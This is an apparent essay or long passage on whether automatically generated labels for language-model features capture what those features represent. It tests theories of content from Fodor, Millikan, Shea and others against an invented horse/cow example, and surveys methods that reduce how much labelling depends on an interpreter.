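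Condition 2 of Fodor's theory requires a state's other causes to depend on the cause that gives it its meaning, but direct interference doesn't depend on that cause. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode could cause a brain state that means "dog" whether or not dogs cause it. Researchers can likewise set a "horse" feature to a high value even if horses no longer activate it. They can do this to almost any feature, so condition 2 would fail for almost every feature. Fodor could exclude such interventions, but he would need a reason that doesn't already assume what the feature means.

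Intermediate steps cause trouble as well, because horses affect a language model's features only through words. Suppose that only the word "horse" activates a feature. If people began calling horses something else, horses would stop activating the feature, but the word "horse" would still activate it. The effect of horses therefore depends on the effect of the word, and the theory implies that the feature means the word. Real features respond to many words, such as "mare" and "saddled", so there may be no single cause on which all the others depend. In that case, the theory gives the feature no content.

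It is also unclear why a cow's effect on the feature should depend on the effect of horses. The natural explanation, that the model misclassifies the cow as a horse, assumes that the feature already means "horse".

### Functions fixed by selection

Ruth Millikan explains content in terms of biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. The heart's thumping noise didn't help them survive, so making noise isn't its function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, so it is malfunctioning. On Millikan's theory, misrepresentation is a malfunction of this kind.

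For Millikan, how a representation is used matters most. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains this with monkeys' calls. The monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that responds is the consumer. The content of the call is the circumstance in which the consumer's response would help it survive. In a network, the layers before the feature act as producers and the layers after it as consumers.

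Wentworth and Petersen apply the idea to training. On their account, a feature represents horses if training optimised it to be active when horses are present, even if it does this imperfectly. A researcher would therefore have to find out how the feature's effects affected the model's loss during training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature was active on 950 training passages about horses and 50 about cows at night. Its effect on later layers lowered the loss by 0.2 on each horse passage and raised it by 0.1 on each cow passage. The total improvement was 950 × 0.2 − 50 × 0.1 = 185, all of it from the horse passages. Training kept the feature because of its effect on those passages, so the feature means "horse" and its activation on cows is a malfunction. If the same activations had also lowered the loss on the cow passages, those passages would have been part of the reason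 training kept the feature, and "horse or cow at night" would be the better answer.

The theory also gives a sensible result for the untrained networks whose features received high-scoring labels. Training never selected those features for anything, so under this theory they have no content, however well their labels fit.

Fodor objects that selection may not single out one content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with imaginary rabbits whose neurons make them freeze when a dog is near. The neurons also respond to anything that looks like a dog, and this broader sensitivity would have kept the rabbits' ancestors alive just as well. Millikan and others reply that only real dogs eat rabbits, so avoiding dogs explains the ancestors' survival. But avoiding predators might explain it even better than avoiding dogs.

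A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post objects that if no ancestor ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one, so it is unclear why the response is a malfunction. The commenter suggests instead counting a response as a mistake if later feedback would remove it. Shea rejects defining functions by future benefits, because almost any effect would be beneficial in some future circumstance, and a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now.

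### Shea's task functions

Shea keeps the appeal to history but adds requirements about what a system does and how it does it. He calls an output a task function if the system produces it robustly, over a range of inputs and conditions, and if it has the right kind of history. An output has that history if natural selection favoured it, learning from feedback reinforced it, or it helped an organism to survive. A designer can also give a system a task function, but that function depends on what the designer had in mind, so it can't explain how content could exist without an interpreter.

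On Shea's account, an internal state represents a condition if the correlation between them directly explains how the system performs its task functions. His example is a device that moves along a line and stops at a power source. One internal value, r, tracks the device's position. Another, t, changes at random until the device happens to recharge, and then stays fixed. The device moves until the difference t − r is zero.

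Suppose the power source is at position 10, so t is 10. When the device is at position 4 and r correctly represents this, the difference between r and t is 6, and the device moves until it reaches 10. If noise makes r too high by 3, r equals 10 when the device is at position 7, so the device stops before reaching the power source. It fails because r misrepresents its position.

If light falls on the line from one side, r also correlates with brightness. The correlation with position explains the device's success directly, but the correlation with brightness explains it only when we add that brightness varies with position. So r represents position rather than brightness.

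For a language model, training provides a history of learning from feedback. Suppose the invented feature makes words like "neighed" and "mane" more likely. These words are common in texts about horses, so the feature's correlation with horses helps explain why the model predicts well. Including cows at night in the feature's content would explain nothing more about this success, so the feature means "horse". A researcher would need to know the feature's effects and training history, as well as its activations, to reach this answer.

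Shea allows that content can remain somewhat indeterminate. In the device, t correlates equally well with the location of a power source and with the location of something worth reaching, and he doesn't think there is a fact about which of the two it represents. Similarly, if the training data contained no cows at night, there may be no fact about whether the feature's content excludes them.

Frances Egan has objected that Shea's account includes a pragmatic element that he doesn't recognise, and that contents play no explanatory role in it. Shea has replied to both objections. The first matters especially for automatic labels, because if what a state represents depends partly on which explanation a researcher is looking for, the theory needs an interpreter.

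### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman challenges any theory that appeals to history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate behaves just as the person would, but neither selection nor learning produced its internal states. If content depends on evolutionary history, Swampman's states have no content, even after a long life.

Shea accepts part of this result. He imagines two macaques that lightning has just created, one that reaches for grapes and one that reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He argues that at first neither gets anything right or wrong, because nothing has yet made one outcome count as success. Once reaching for grapes has fed the first macaque and feedback has reinforced the habit, its reaches can succeed or fail, and its states can begin to have content. Reaching to the right has done nothing similar for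 the second macaque, so that habit is still neither correct nor incorrect.

Landau and Keren see this as helpful for AI, since it allows content to come from learning rather than evolution. It covers ordinary language models, which have a training history. It also covers copies of those models, whose weights result from the same training.

A closer parallel to Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. If its weights stayed fixed, this accidental model, unlike the macaque, would never acquire task functions by learning, however long people used it. On a historical theory, its features would have no content and the trained model's would, even though every label and intervention would work equally well on both. A defender of the theory can accept this, but then researchers couldn't establish a feature's content by examining the network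 alone.

### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city because the arrangement of its marks matches the arrangement of the streets, even though the map isn't correlated with the city in the way smoke is correlated with fire. On structural theories, a group of states can represent a group of things if the relations among the states match the relations among the things, and if the system exploits this match. In Yetman's example, someone who could use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting the information it carries about the streets.

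Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) that suggests language models use such structure. They gave a model 60 examples of colour names paired with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In another version, they rotated the whole system, so every name had a different code but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model had probably never seen these pairs in training, yet it did about as well, at 36%.

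The same result illustrates the main objection to structural theories. The relations between colours fit the usual codes and the rotated ones equally well, so the 60 examples in the experiment had to determine which code went with which name. Putnam's permutations raised the same problem for words, and requiring the system to exploit the structure is an attempt to solve it.

A researcher applying a structural theory to the invented feature would need to know how the feature relates to other features and how later layers use those relations. If the model uses an arrangement of animals in which the feature has the place of "horse", the activation of 6 on the cow puts the cow in the wrong place and is a mistake. But an arrangement in which that place is "horse or cow at night" might fit nearly as well.

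Apparent matches can also arise by chance. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, which shows that larger models have more accidental correlations between activations and properties. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many similarities others had reported between models disappeared, though some local ones remained.

### Role in inference

On functional role theories, a state's content depends on what leads to it, what it leads to, and how it combines with other states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* draws on this tradition when it requires a feature to play a causal role in the model's behaviour. To apply these theories, researchers would have to trace the feature's connections to other features and to the output.

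For the text about the dark paddock, they could look at what the model does next when the feature is active. If the model treats the animal as something that neighs and carries riders, the feature has the role of "horse", and the 6 is a mistake. If it stays neutral between neighing and mooing, the role is closer to "horse or cow at night".

The usual objection is that a state has too many connections. The connection from "horse" to "animal" seems essential to meaning "horse", while a connection to the name of a famous racehorse does not. Without a way to separate essential connections from the rest, any change in a model's connections would change the content of its features, and two models would hardly ever represent the same thing. A holist can accept that contents are only similar from one model to another.

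Another difficulty is that connections among internal states resemble the entries in Harnad's Chinese dictionary, which define symbols only by other symbols. For a state to be about horses, its role has to include relations between the network and the world, and the theory then needs one of the other accounts to explain which of those relations matter.

### Criteria for language models

Some philosophers have tried to state what counts as a representation in a language model without first choosing between these theories. Harding (2023) proposed that a representation must carry information about a property, that the model must use this information in a task, and that misrepresentation must be possible. Yetman discusses these three criteria, which match the conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

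The criterion of use excludes information that is present but unused. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is useful, information in a usable format, and information that a system uses. For example, signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before that information is in a usable format.

Yetman proposes that a state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in this behaviour. Yetman means these conditions to be sufficient together, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. Unlike Harding's criteria, they don't tie representation to a single task. For example, a map of Toronto helps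 to explain how its owner finds any place in the city.

Yetman also drops Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. But the accuracy of a representation does not always determine whether its user succeeds. Someone who navigates with an accurate map and a reversed compass will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right.

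These examples show that the link between accuracy and success depends on how the system uses the representation. They don't show that a representation can be incapable of error, since both maps could be wrong and one of them is. Yetman does offer knowledge as such a case in a footnote, since it is a representational state but nobody can know something false. Harding could answer that knowledge involves belief, which is a kind of state that can be false.

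Yetman's conditions include no requirement about error, and they don't settle whether the feature makes a mistake when it activates on a cow at night. The feature carries information both about horses and about the broader category "horses or cows at night", and the same behaviour could count as robust in relation to either. Yetman aims to show that models have representations and deliberately remains neutral on what they represent. Harding's third criterion requires that mistakes be possible, but it doesn't determine whether this activation is one.

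### Words or the world

Training rewards a language model for predicting text, so its features may represent text rather than the world. Petersen thinks a model that outputs "the earth is flat" may be doing well by its own standard, which is predicting the next tokens. He compares the model to Wikipedia, which he thinks can misrepresent something only because of how people read it.

Shea's theory makes this worry more precise. Cells in a frog's eye respond to little black things, which helps frogs survive because little black things tend to be nutritious flying objects. On Shea's account, the cells represent nutritious flying objects, because their correlation with those objects explains the frogs' survival more directly than their correlation with little black things does.

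A language model succeeds when it predicts the next token correctly. The correlation between the invented feature and horses explains this success only if we add that people who write about horses tend to use certain words. The feature's correlation with those words explains it directly. By the standard Shea applies to the frog, the feature's content might be closer to "words about horses are coming" than to "horse".

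Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to resist this conclusion. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", on descriptions in many languages and on images. These inputs have no words in common, but they all have to do with the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't represent particular words. It could still represent "text or image about the bridge", since all the inputs share that property too.

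Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to play the board game Othello using only lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. According to Yetman, 99.98% of its moves were legal even when its training data left out a quarter of the possible games, so it can't have relied on memorised sequences. This leaves open whether it represented the board or only complicated patterns in the lists of moves.

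For a model trained only to predict text, theories based on selection seem to favour content about text. The 6 on the cow could still be a mistake, since the text isn't about a horse. Later training that rewards correct answers could favour content about the world, because success would then depend partly on what horses are like. But people or other models usually decide which answers to reward, and they can be wrong.

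### Directions that a second network finds

SAE directions raise a problem for any theory that assigns functions to features. An SAE is trained to find directions that reconstruct activations well, whether or not the language model uses them. In the same language model, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature with a small SAE and three with a larger one. It seems unlikely that the language model's training selected for both sets.

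A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If an SAE feature for cats is also active on raccoons, the model may be misrepresenting raccoons as cats, or the SAE may have found a slightly wrong direction.

The six-text example can show how this might happen. Suppose the model has one direction, h, that it uses for horses, and another, n, at right angles to it, that it uses for animals in the dark. Both have length one. The SAE finds a mixture of the two:

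d = 0.8h + 0.6n

Suppose also that the feature's value is how far an activation vector extends along d. If the two horse texts produce the vectors 11.25h and 10h, the feature has the values 9 and 8. If the cow text produces 10n, the feature has the value 0.6 × 10 = 6. These are the activations in the example, although the model's own horse direction is inactive on the cow text. The 6 comes from the way the SAE measured the model's activations, not from an error in the model.

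Even a direction the model uses may not have a function of its own. Another commenter doubts that training acts on individual parts. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each part responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantulas' legs, as long as it had enough parts in the right arrangement. A later part might also correct an earlier one, so that an error in one feature never becomes an error of the whole model.

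A defender of function-based theories of content can reply that training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, which gives individual parts of a network a more detailed history of selection than most biological neurons have. To apply this reply to an SAE direction, a researcher would have to show that later layers respond to that direction in particular and that training shaped their response.

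### Triggers and effects

The theories also differ in how much weight they give to the inputs that activate a feature and to the feature's effects. Dretske's theory focuses on the inputs, Millikan's on the effects, and Shea's on both. This difference matters little when inputs and effects suggest the same label. But one feature in Bricken and colleagues' small model is active on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science, and makes next tokens like "magnetic" and "scattering" more likely. A label based on its inputs would describe it as a feature for "the" in a certain kind of text, while one based on its effects would say it is about the noun that comes next.

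Such a feature might not describe anything. Petersen distinguishes states that represent how the world is from states that represent how the system would like the world to be. If the feature is the second kind, its content is closer to an instruction, such as "write a term from materials science". An instruction can't be true or false, although it can still be a bad one.

In the cow example, the inputs alone suggest "horse or cow at night". If the feature makes "neighed" more likely, a theory like Millikan's implies that it means "horse", because this effect usually helps only when the text is about a horse. A label that described only the inputs could therefore get the content wrong even if it predicted every activation.

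A feature's effects can also mislead us about its content. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed that its physical form was the bridge. The feature never reaches that value in ordinary use, so training can't have selected it for its effects at that value. On theories that appeal to selection, the experiment is useful evidence that the feature affects talk about the bridge, but producing the claim about Claude's physical form isn't part of the feature's function.

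### Error as bad prediction

Some commenters replying to Wentworth and Petersen argue that this history is unnecessary. One proposes that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer confidently expects a horse and sees a cow, the response was wrong. If the observer considers brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night".

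This is easy to apply to a language model. Suppose that just before the end of the third text, after "In the dark paddock something tossed its head and stamped; it was a", the model gives "horse" a 95% chance of being the next word and "cow" a 5% chance. The actual word is "cow", so the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model had given each word 50%, the loss would have been about 0.7. Nobody has to interpret the feature to compare a prediction with the next token, and the method would work equally well for the accidental copy of a trained network.

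But good predictions don't always require true representations. Suppose the story's narrator mistakes the cow for a horse, and the text continues "it was a horse". A model that represents the animal as a cow and the narrator as mistaken should predict "horse", as would a model that represents the animal as a horse. The two models could have the same loss on this word, although only the second misrepresents the animal.

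The commenter could answer that the two models would make different predictions later, perhaps when the narrator returns in daylight. This is a good answer, but it makes the feature's content depend on its role in many predictions, so we again have to decide which connections matter. A bad prediction also shows only that something in the model went wrong. To trace the error to the horse feature, a researcher would have to change only that feature and see whether the prediction improved.

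## Changes to the method that reduce the dependence

Researchers can change the labelling procedure so that less of it depends on an interpreter, even though nobody has a complete theory of what makes a feature represent horses. The procedure relies on meaning when someone chooses the texts, when the explainer reads them, when it puts the label into words, when the scorer reads the label, and when a reader infers from it what the feature represents.

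### Labels in a formal language

Readers can take a label like "references to coffee" to mean the word, the drink or anything to do with cafés. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this ambiguity by making the explainer write in a small formal language with three basic building blocks. They modelled the language on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

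| Block | What it matches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string | "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | Any form of the word | "colors", "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | Any word in the category | "red", "blue" |

Blocks can follow one another, stand as alternatives or be optional. An explainer can also restrict a block to a topic. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

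One feature of GPT-2 Small activates on times of day followed by "p.m.", and its formal label is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. The first block matches an expression for a time, and the second matches the string "p.m." directly after it, so the label matches "7:30 p.m." but not "7:30 a.m." or "half past seven in the evening". Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate features, given only the labels. Everyone given the formal label for this feature included "p.m." in their phrases. One person given a free-text label took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. People did as well or better with formal labels than with free-text ones on 9 of 12 features.

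Automatic scores were less favourable. The table gives average scores for GPT-2 Small and includes two free-text methods, one based on Paulo and colleagues' procedure and one based on OpenAI's. "Clarity" measures whether texts that a model writes from the label activate the feature. "Faithfulness" measures whether the label fits what GPT-2 writes when researchers amplify the feature.

| Measure | Formal labels | Free text (Paulo) | Free text (OpenAI) |
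|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Boggust and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that formal labels match the accuracy of natural language. Across six measures and three sets of features, the formal labels had a lower average than the better free-text method in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Their statistical test, which allows a shortfall of 5%, supports the conclusion for clarity on all three sets, but for only two of the other measures, on one set each. Part of the gap may arise because the models learned the formal language from a short description and a few examples, and sometimes made mistakes in its grammar.

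The formal labels were more consistent. When the explainer received different samples of texts for the same feature, it wrote an identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two free-text methods. Some of the variation in ordinary labels comes from the explainer's choice of phrase, and a smaller language reduces it. (An explainer can also make the same mistake consistently.)

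How much a formal label relies on meaning depends on its blocks. A computer can check `[:symbol p.m.:]` by comparing characters. It could check `[:lexeme horse:]` against a list of word forms, and on the six invented texts this label would match the first two and score 0.84, the same as "horses". But `[:field horse:]` should also match "mare", so applying it requires knowing that mares are horses. Likewise, `@{:context night:}([:lexeme cow:])` requires deciding whether a dark paddock implies night. In Boggust and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the labels and made these decisions.

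A block that stands for a topic therefore reintroduces the dependence on meaning. The brackets determine how blocks combine, but not what belongs in a field, so Lewis's complaint about Markerese applies to `[:field horse:]` as much as to HUMAN or MALE. People may also misread a field. The label `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but people may wrongly infer that "guitarist" would activate it. Fields are more common in labels for later layers, where features are more abstract, so the formal language reduces the dependence least in those layers.

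### Labels that a computer can run

If the label is a program, a computer can run it to predict activations, and no scorer has to understand anything. The feature that Ronge and colleagues found responding to both coffee and coffins needs only one line of code:

`"coff" in token`

This explanation predicts a high activation on "coffin", which the label "references to coffee" did not. A person who had never heard of coffee could check that prediction.

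Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, built programs of this kind for every neuron in a small six-layer language model. For each neuron they started with ten of the texts that activated it most strongly. Their software does the following:

1. It finds the token with the highest activation in each text, and keeps only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half that value.
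2. It replaces each remaining token with a blank one to find out which of them the neuron depends on.
3. It tries substitutes for the important tokens, and keeps those that still produce at least half the activation.
4. It combines the results in a graph that links each activating token to the context it needs.

One of these graphs predicts an activation on "except" when certain words come before it. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests the substitutes in step 3, so that step uses some knowledge of human language. But the software adds a suggestion to the graph only if the neuron activates on it.

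Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on ten other strongly activating texts per neuron. The F1 score averaged 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last, compared with 0.53 and 0.27 for a simple table of activating tokens. Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract things that people can express in many different words, and a graph of particular words covers these poorly. Foote and colleagues suggest matching abstract concepts instead of exact tokens, for instance by comparing a language model's word vectors. That might raise the scores, but the graphs would then depend on which words a language model had learned to treat as similar.

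The invented horse feature shows the same trade-off. The code `"horse" in text` gives the right answer for five of the six texts. A programmer could cover the cow text by also testing for "cow" together with "dark", but the program would still miss "The barn lights were out and the heifers were restless." Each repair adds more strings, whereas someone who understands "cows at night" can apply it to new sentences.

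Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used longer programs, and applied them to attention heads instead of features. An attention head is one unit of a layer's attention part. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens it draws information from. Claude Sonnet 4 received examples of a head's weights and wrote a Python program to reproduce them from the text alone. The grade is the overlap between the real weights A and the predicted weights Â:

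overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is (0.7 + 0) / (1 + 0.3), or about 0.54.

For each head, Hayes and colleagues then searched the whole collection of programs for the one with the greatest overlap. The best match was the program Claude had written for that head only 4.2% of the time in GPT-2 and 0.1% of the time in another model, TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, the search raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67. Claude's interpretation of a head was thus a poor guide to that head, and much of the fit came from a search that only compares numbers. For GPT-2, the paper gives the average overlap after this search as 69% in its main text and 0.61 in an appendix.

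A program that outputs weights can also replace the head while the model runs. The correlation score was originally an easier substitute for this kind of test. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. In TinyLlama, however, switching off the same heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone, so some of the success came from replacing heads that the model hardly needed.

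The programs may also call spaCy and NLTK, code libraries for analysing language. A program that uses a library to find the subject of a sentence runs without a scorer but relies on knowledge of grammar that people built into the library. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used neither such knowledge nor a language model. They converted small recurrent networks into simple state machines and searched for formulas that reproduced them. The method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed, but nobody has shown that it can produce a program for a feature like the one for horses.

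Programs improve the evidence about which inputs activate a feature, but they don't settle whether it represents horses or text about horses.

### Tests that an agent writes

Testing a label can reveal its errors only on the texts chosen for the test. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes a label and then writes its own test texts: some that should activate the feature, some that shouldn't, borderline cases, and texts designed to make the label fail. The agent runs them through Gemma-2-2B and an SAE, compares the actual activations with those it expected, and revises the label. By default it stops after three rounds, or earlier if the label reaches 80% accuracy and the agent's confidence reaches 85%.

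Such an agent could test the label "references to coffee" by writing a sentence about a coffin. The feature's activation on that sentence would refute the label, whatever the agent believed. But the agent would first have to think of coffins, and an explainer that hadn't noticed the letters "coff" might not. In the horse example, an agent that never suspected darkness mattered could write a hundred sentences about cows in daylight and become more confident in the wrong label. The choice of texts therefore still depends on the agent's understanding.

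### Replacing Texas with California

Interventions give evidence that depends less on the explainer. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first worked out the state or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers found features with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They examined the texts that activated these features and sorted the features into groups with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They fixed the groups and labels before measuring the effects of any intervention.

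They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features labelled "California", which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's output changed to "Sacramento". Other interventions had equally specific effects. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it output words that weren't capitals.

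The explainer's interpretation of the excerpts can't cause the model to answer "Sacramento". If the "Texas" features had actually responded to cowboys and the "California" features to beaches, there would have been little reason to expect the name of California's capital. Researchers need to understand the labels to work out what the intervention should do, but they can look up California's capital in an atlas and check whether the model's answer matches it exactly.

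The check has practical limits. Some replacements required a stronger intervention, particularly swapping Texas for a place that isn't a US state. When the researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder's features, the output matched the original model's only about half the time, so features of this kind don't capture everything the model does.

A deeper limit is that features with different contents could produce the same effects. The features labelled "Texas" might represent Texas, text about Texas, or an instruction to write "Austin". If the "California" features have the corresponding content in each case, all three accounts predict "Sacramento". Moving from one account to another changes the content assigned to both groups together, much as Putnam's permutation changes the reference of every word together.

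Further interventions can exclude some of these accounts. If the prompt asked for the state's largest city instead of its capital, activating the "California" features should still produce "Sacramento" if they represent an instruction to write that word, but "Los Angeles" if they represent California. Researchers ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features they had found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt each time, so the synonym features don't just stand for English words, although the intervention had to be about six times as strong as the features' normal activation.

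Such experiments cannot distinguish "Texas" from "text about Texas", because both would lead to the same answer about the largest city. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare such cases to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. People notice no difference when they look at the filings, weigh them or pick them up, but they can tell them apart with a magnet.

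They think neither a good label score nor a successful intervention establishes that a feature corresponds to the concept named in its label. In their view, that would require evidence about what the model would have done on the same input under an intervention that nobody performed, and they regard such counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. Even this evidence may not distinguish "Texas" from "text about Texas", because a language model receives information about Texas only as text. To choose between those labels, a researcher needs a theory of what determines a feature's content, perhaps one based on the feature's function in training.

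### Describing a feature by its effects

Researchers can also use interventions to write a label. They amplify a feature, record which tokens become more likely, and have an explainer describe those tokens. For the invented horse feature, the tokens might include "neighed" and "mane". This approach doesn't require searching a large collection of texts for ones that activate the feature, so the label depends less on which texts people chose.

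*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two methods that label a feature from its effects on the model's output. The researchers tested whether each label fitted the inputs that activate the feature and whether it fitted the feature's effects. Combining the two methods with the usual one, which uses the texts that activate a feature most strongly, consistently gave the best results on both tests. Output-based descriptions were often more abstract than input-based ones, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither did alone.

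This supports treating inputs and effects as separate evidence about a feature. The explainer is still needed, but it now has to interpret a list of tokens. If amplifying a feature makes "stable", "bit" and "mount" more likely, the feature could be for horses or for computing, and the list gives less context than the excerpts would have.

Changing the unit that researchers label has a similarly limited effect. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, replaced SAE directions with groups of neurons that tend to be active together. They arranged the activations of a feed-forward layer in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looked for two smaller tables whose product approximates it:

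A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes one group of neurons. Y contains no negative numbers and records how much each group contributes on each token, so a researcher can trace a feature directly to the tokens that shaped it.

More than 75% of these features responded more strongly to sentences written to fit their labels than to neutral ones. They were also better than SAE features at steering the model's output towards the labelled concept. Since each feature consists of the model's own neurons, there is less reason to worry that it is an artifact of a second network. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels and judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, so the labelling still relied on a model that already understood English.

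### New words for machine concepts

Labelling a feature in English assumes that English has a suitable phrase for it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that neural networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. Joshi and colleagues add that studying a model may reveal structure we have no words for, and they cite Hewitt and colleagues (2025) for the idea that we may need to coin them. They also cite Ayonrinde (2025), who sees interpretation as working in both directions and proposes teaching machine concepts to people. There is some evidence that people can learn this way. Joshi and colleagues report that concepts interpreted from a model have helped chess grandmasters improve.

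How much a new word helps depends on how people learn it. Suppose a researcher uses "blick" for whatever the invented feature responds to. Defining it as "horses, or cows at night" only abbreviates an English phrase. If she instead defines it as "whatever activates this feature", the label is true by definition, but nobody can use it to predict anything without running the network.

The researcher could instead teach the word by example, without needing an explainer to put the feature's pattern into words. A learner would read texts, guess how strongly the feature activates on each, and then see the real activation. When the learner had practiced enough, the researcher could give a test on new texts. Accurate guesses would show that the learner had picked up a pattern in the feature's responses, whether or not any English phrase describes it.

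This would be slow for one feature, and a person could not do it for millions. The learner might also generalise wrongly beyond the texts used in the test, as someone might take "green" to mean grue, but people face that risk with every word they learn from examples. With a new word, the method no longer assumes that our vocabulary fits the feature, but it still depends on the learner to read the texts and see what they have in common.

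### Making the dependence harmless

A description written for people ultimately has to use words they understand or can learn. A program can monitor a feature without such words, but telling someone what the program detects requires a human language. Researchers therefore can't remove the dependence on meaning from labels meant to inform people.

Changes to the method can make the dependence on an interpreter harmless. A geologist's report also uses words that its readers already understand, but this doesn't weaken the report because the evidence comes from the rocks. With automatic labels, an interpreter often supplies the evidence as well as the meaning of the words.

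Researchers can test whether a result depends on a label's meaning by replacing the label with a meaningless tag. If a scorer receives "label 7" instead of "horses", it can't predict any activations, so the score disappears. If researchers call the "Texas" and "California" features group A and group B, replacing A with B still changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Researchers still need the original labels to explain why this result supports one interpretation over another.

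Researchers can realistically aim to support a label with evidence that doesn't depend on the explainer's reading of the texts. To test the label "horses", they could run the network on sentences about mares and sentences about cows at night, all written by people who hadn't seen the label. They could also replace the feature with one for cows and check whether the model then writes stories in which the animals moo. These results could refute the label even if a skilled reader of excerpts had suggested it.

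In the table below, "closed" means the change removes the need to understand meaning at that point. "Narrowed" means the change reduces that need or makes mistakes detectable from activations or outputs, and "open" means the dependence is mostly unchanged.

| Change | Choosing texts | Reading texts | Words of the label | Scoring | From label to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regexes | Open | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open |
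| Graphs of tokens | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Python programs for attention heads | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Closed | Open |
| Tests that an agent writes | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Open | Open |
| Interventions such as the Texas replacement | Open | Narrowed | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Output-based descriptions | Narrowed | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed |
| Features built from neuron groups | Open | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed |
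| New words taught by example | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open | Open |
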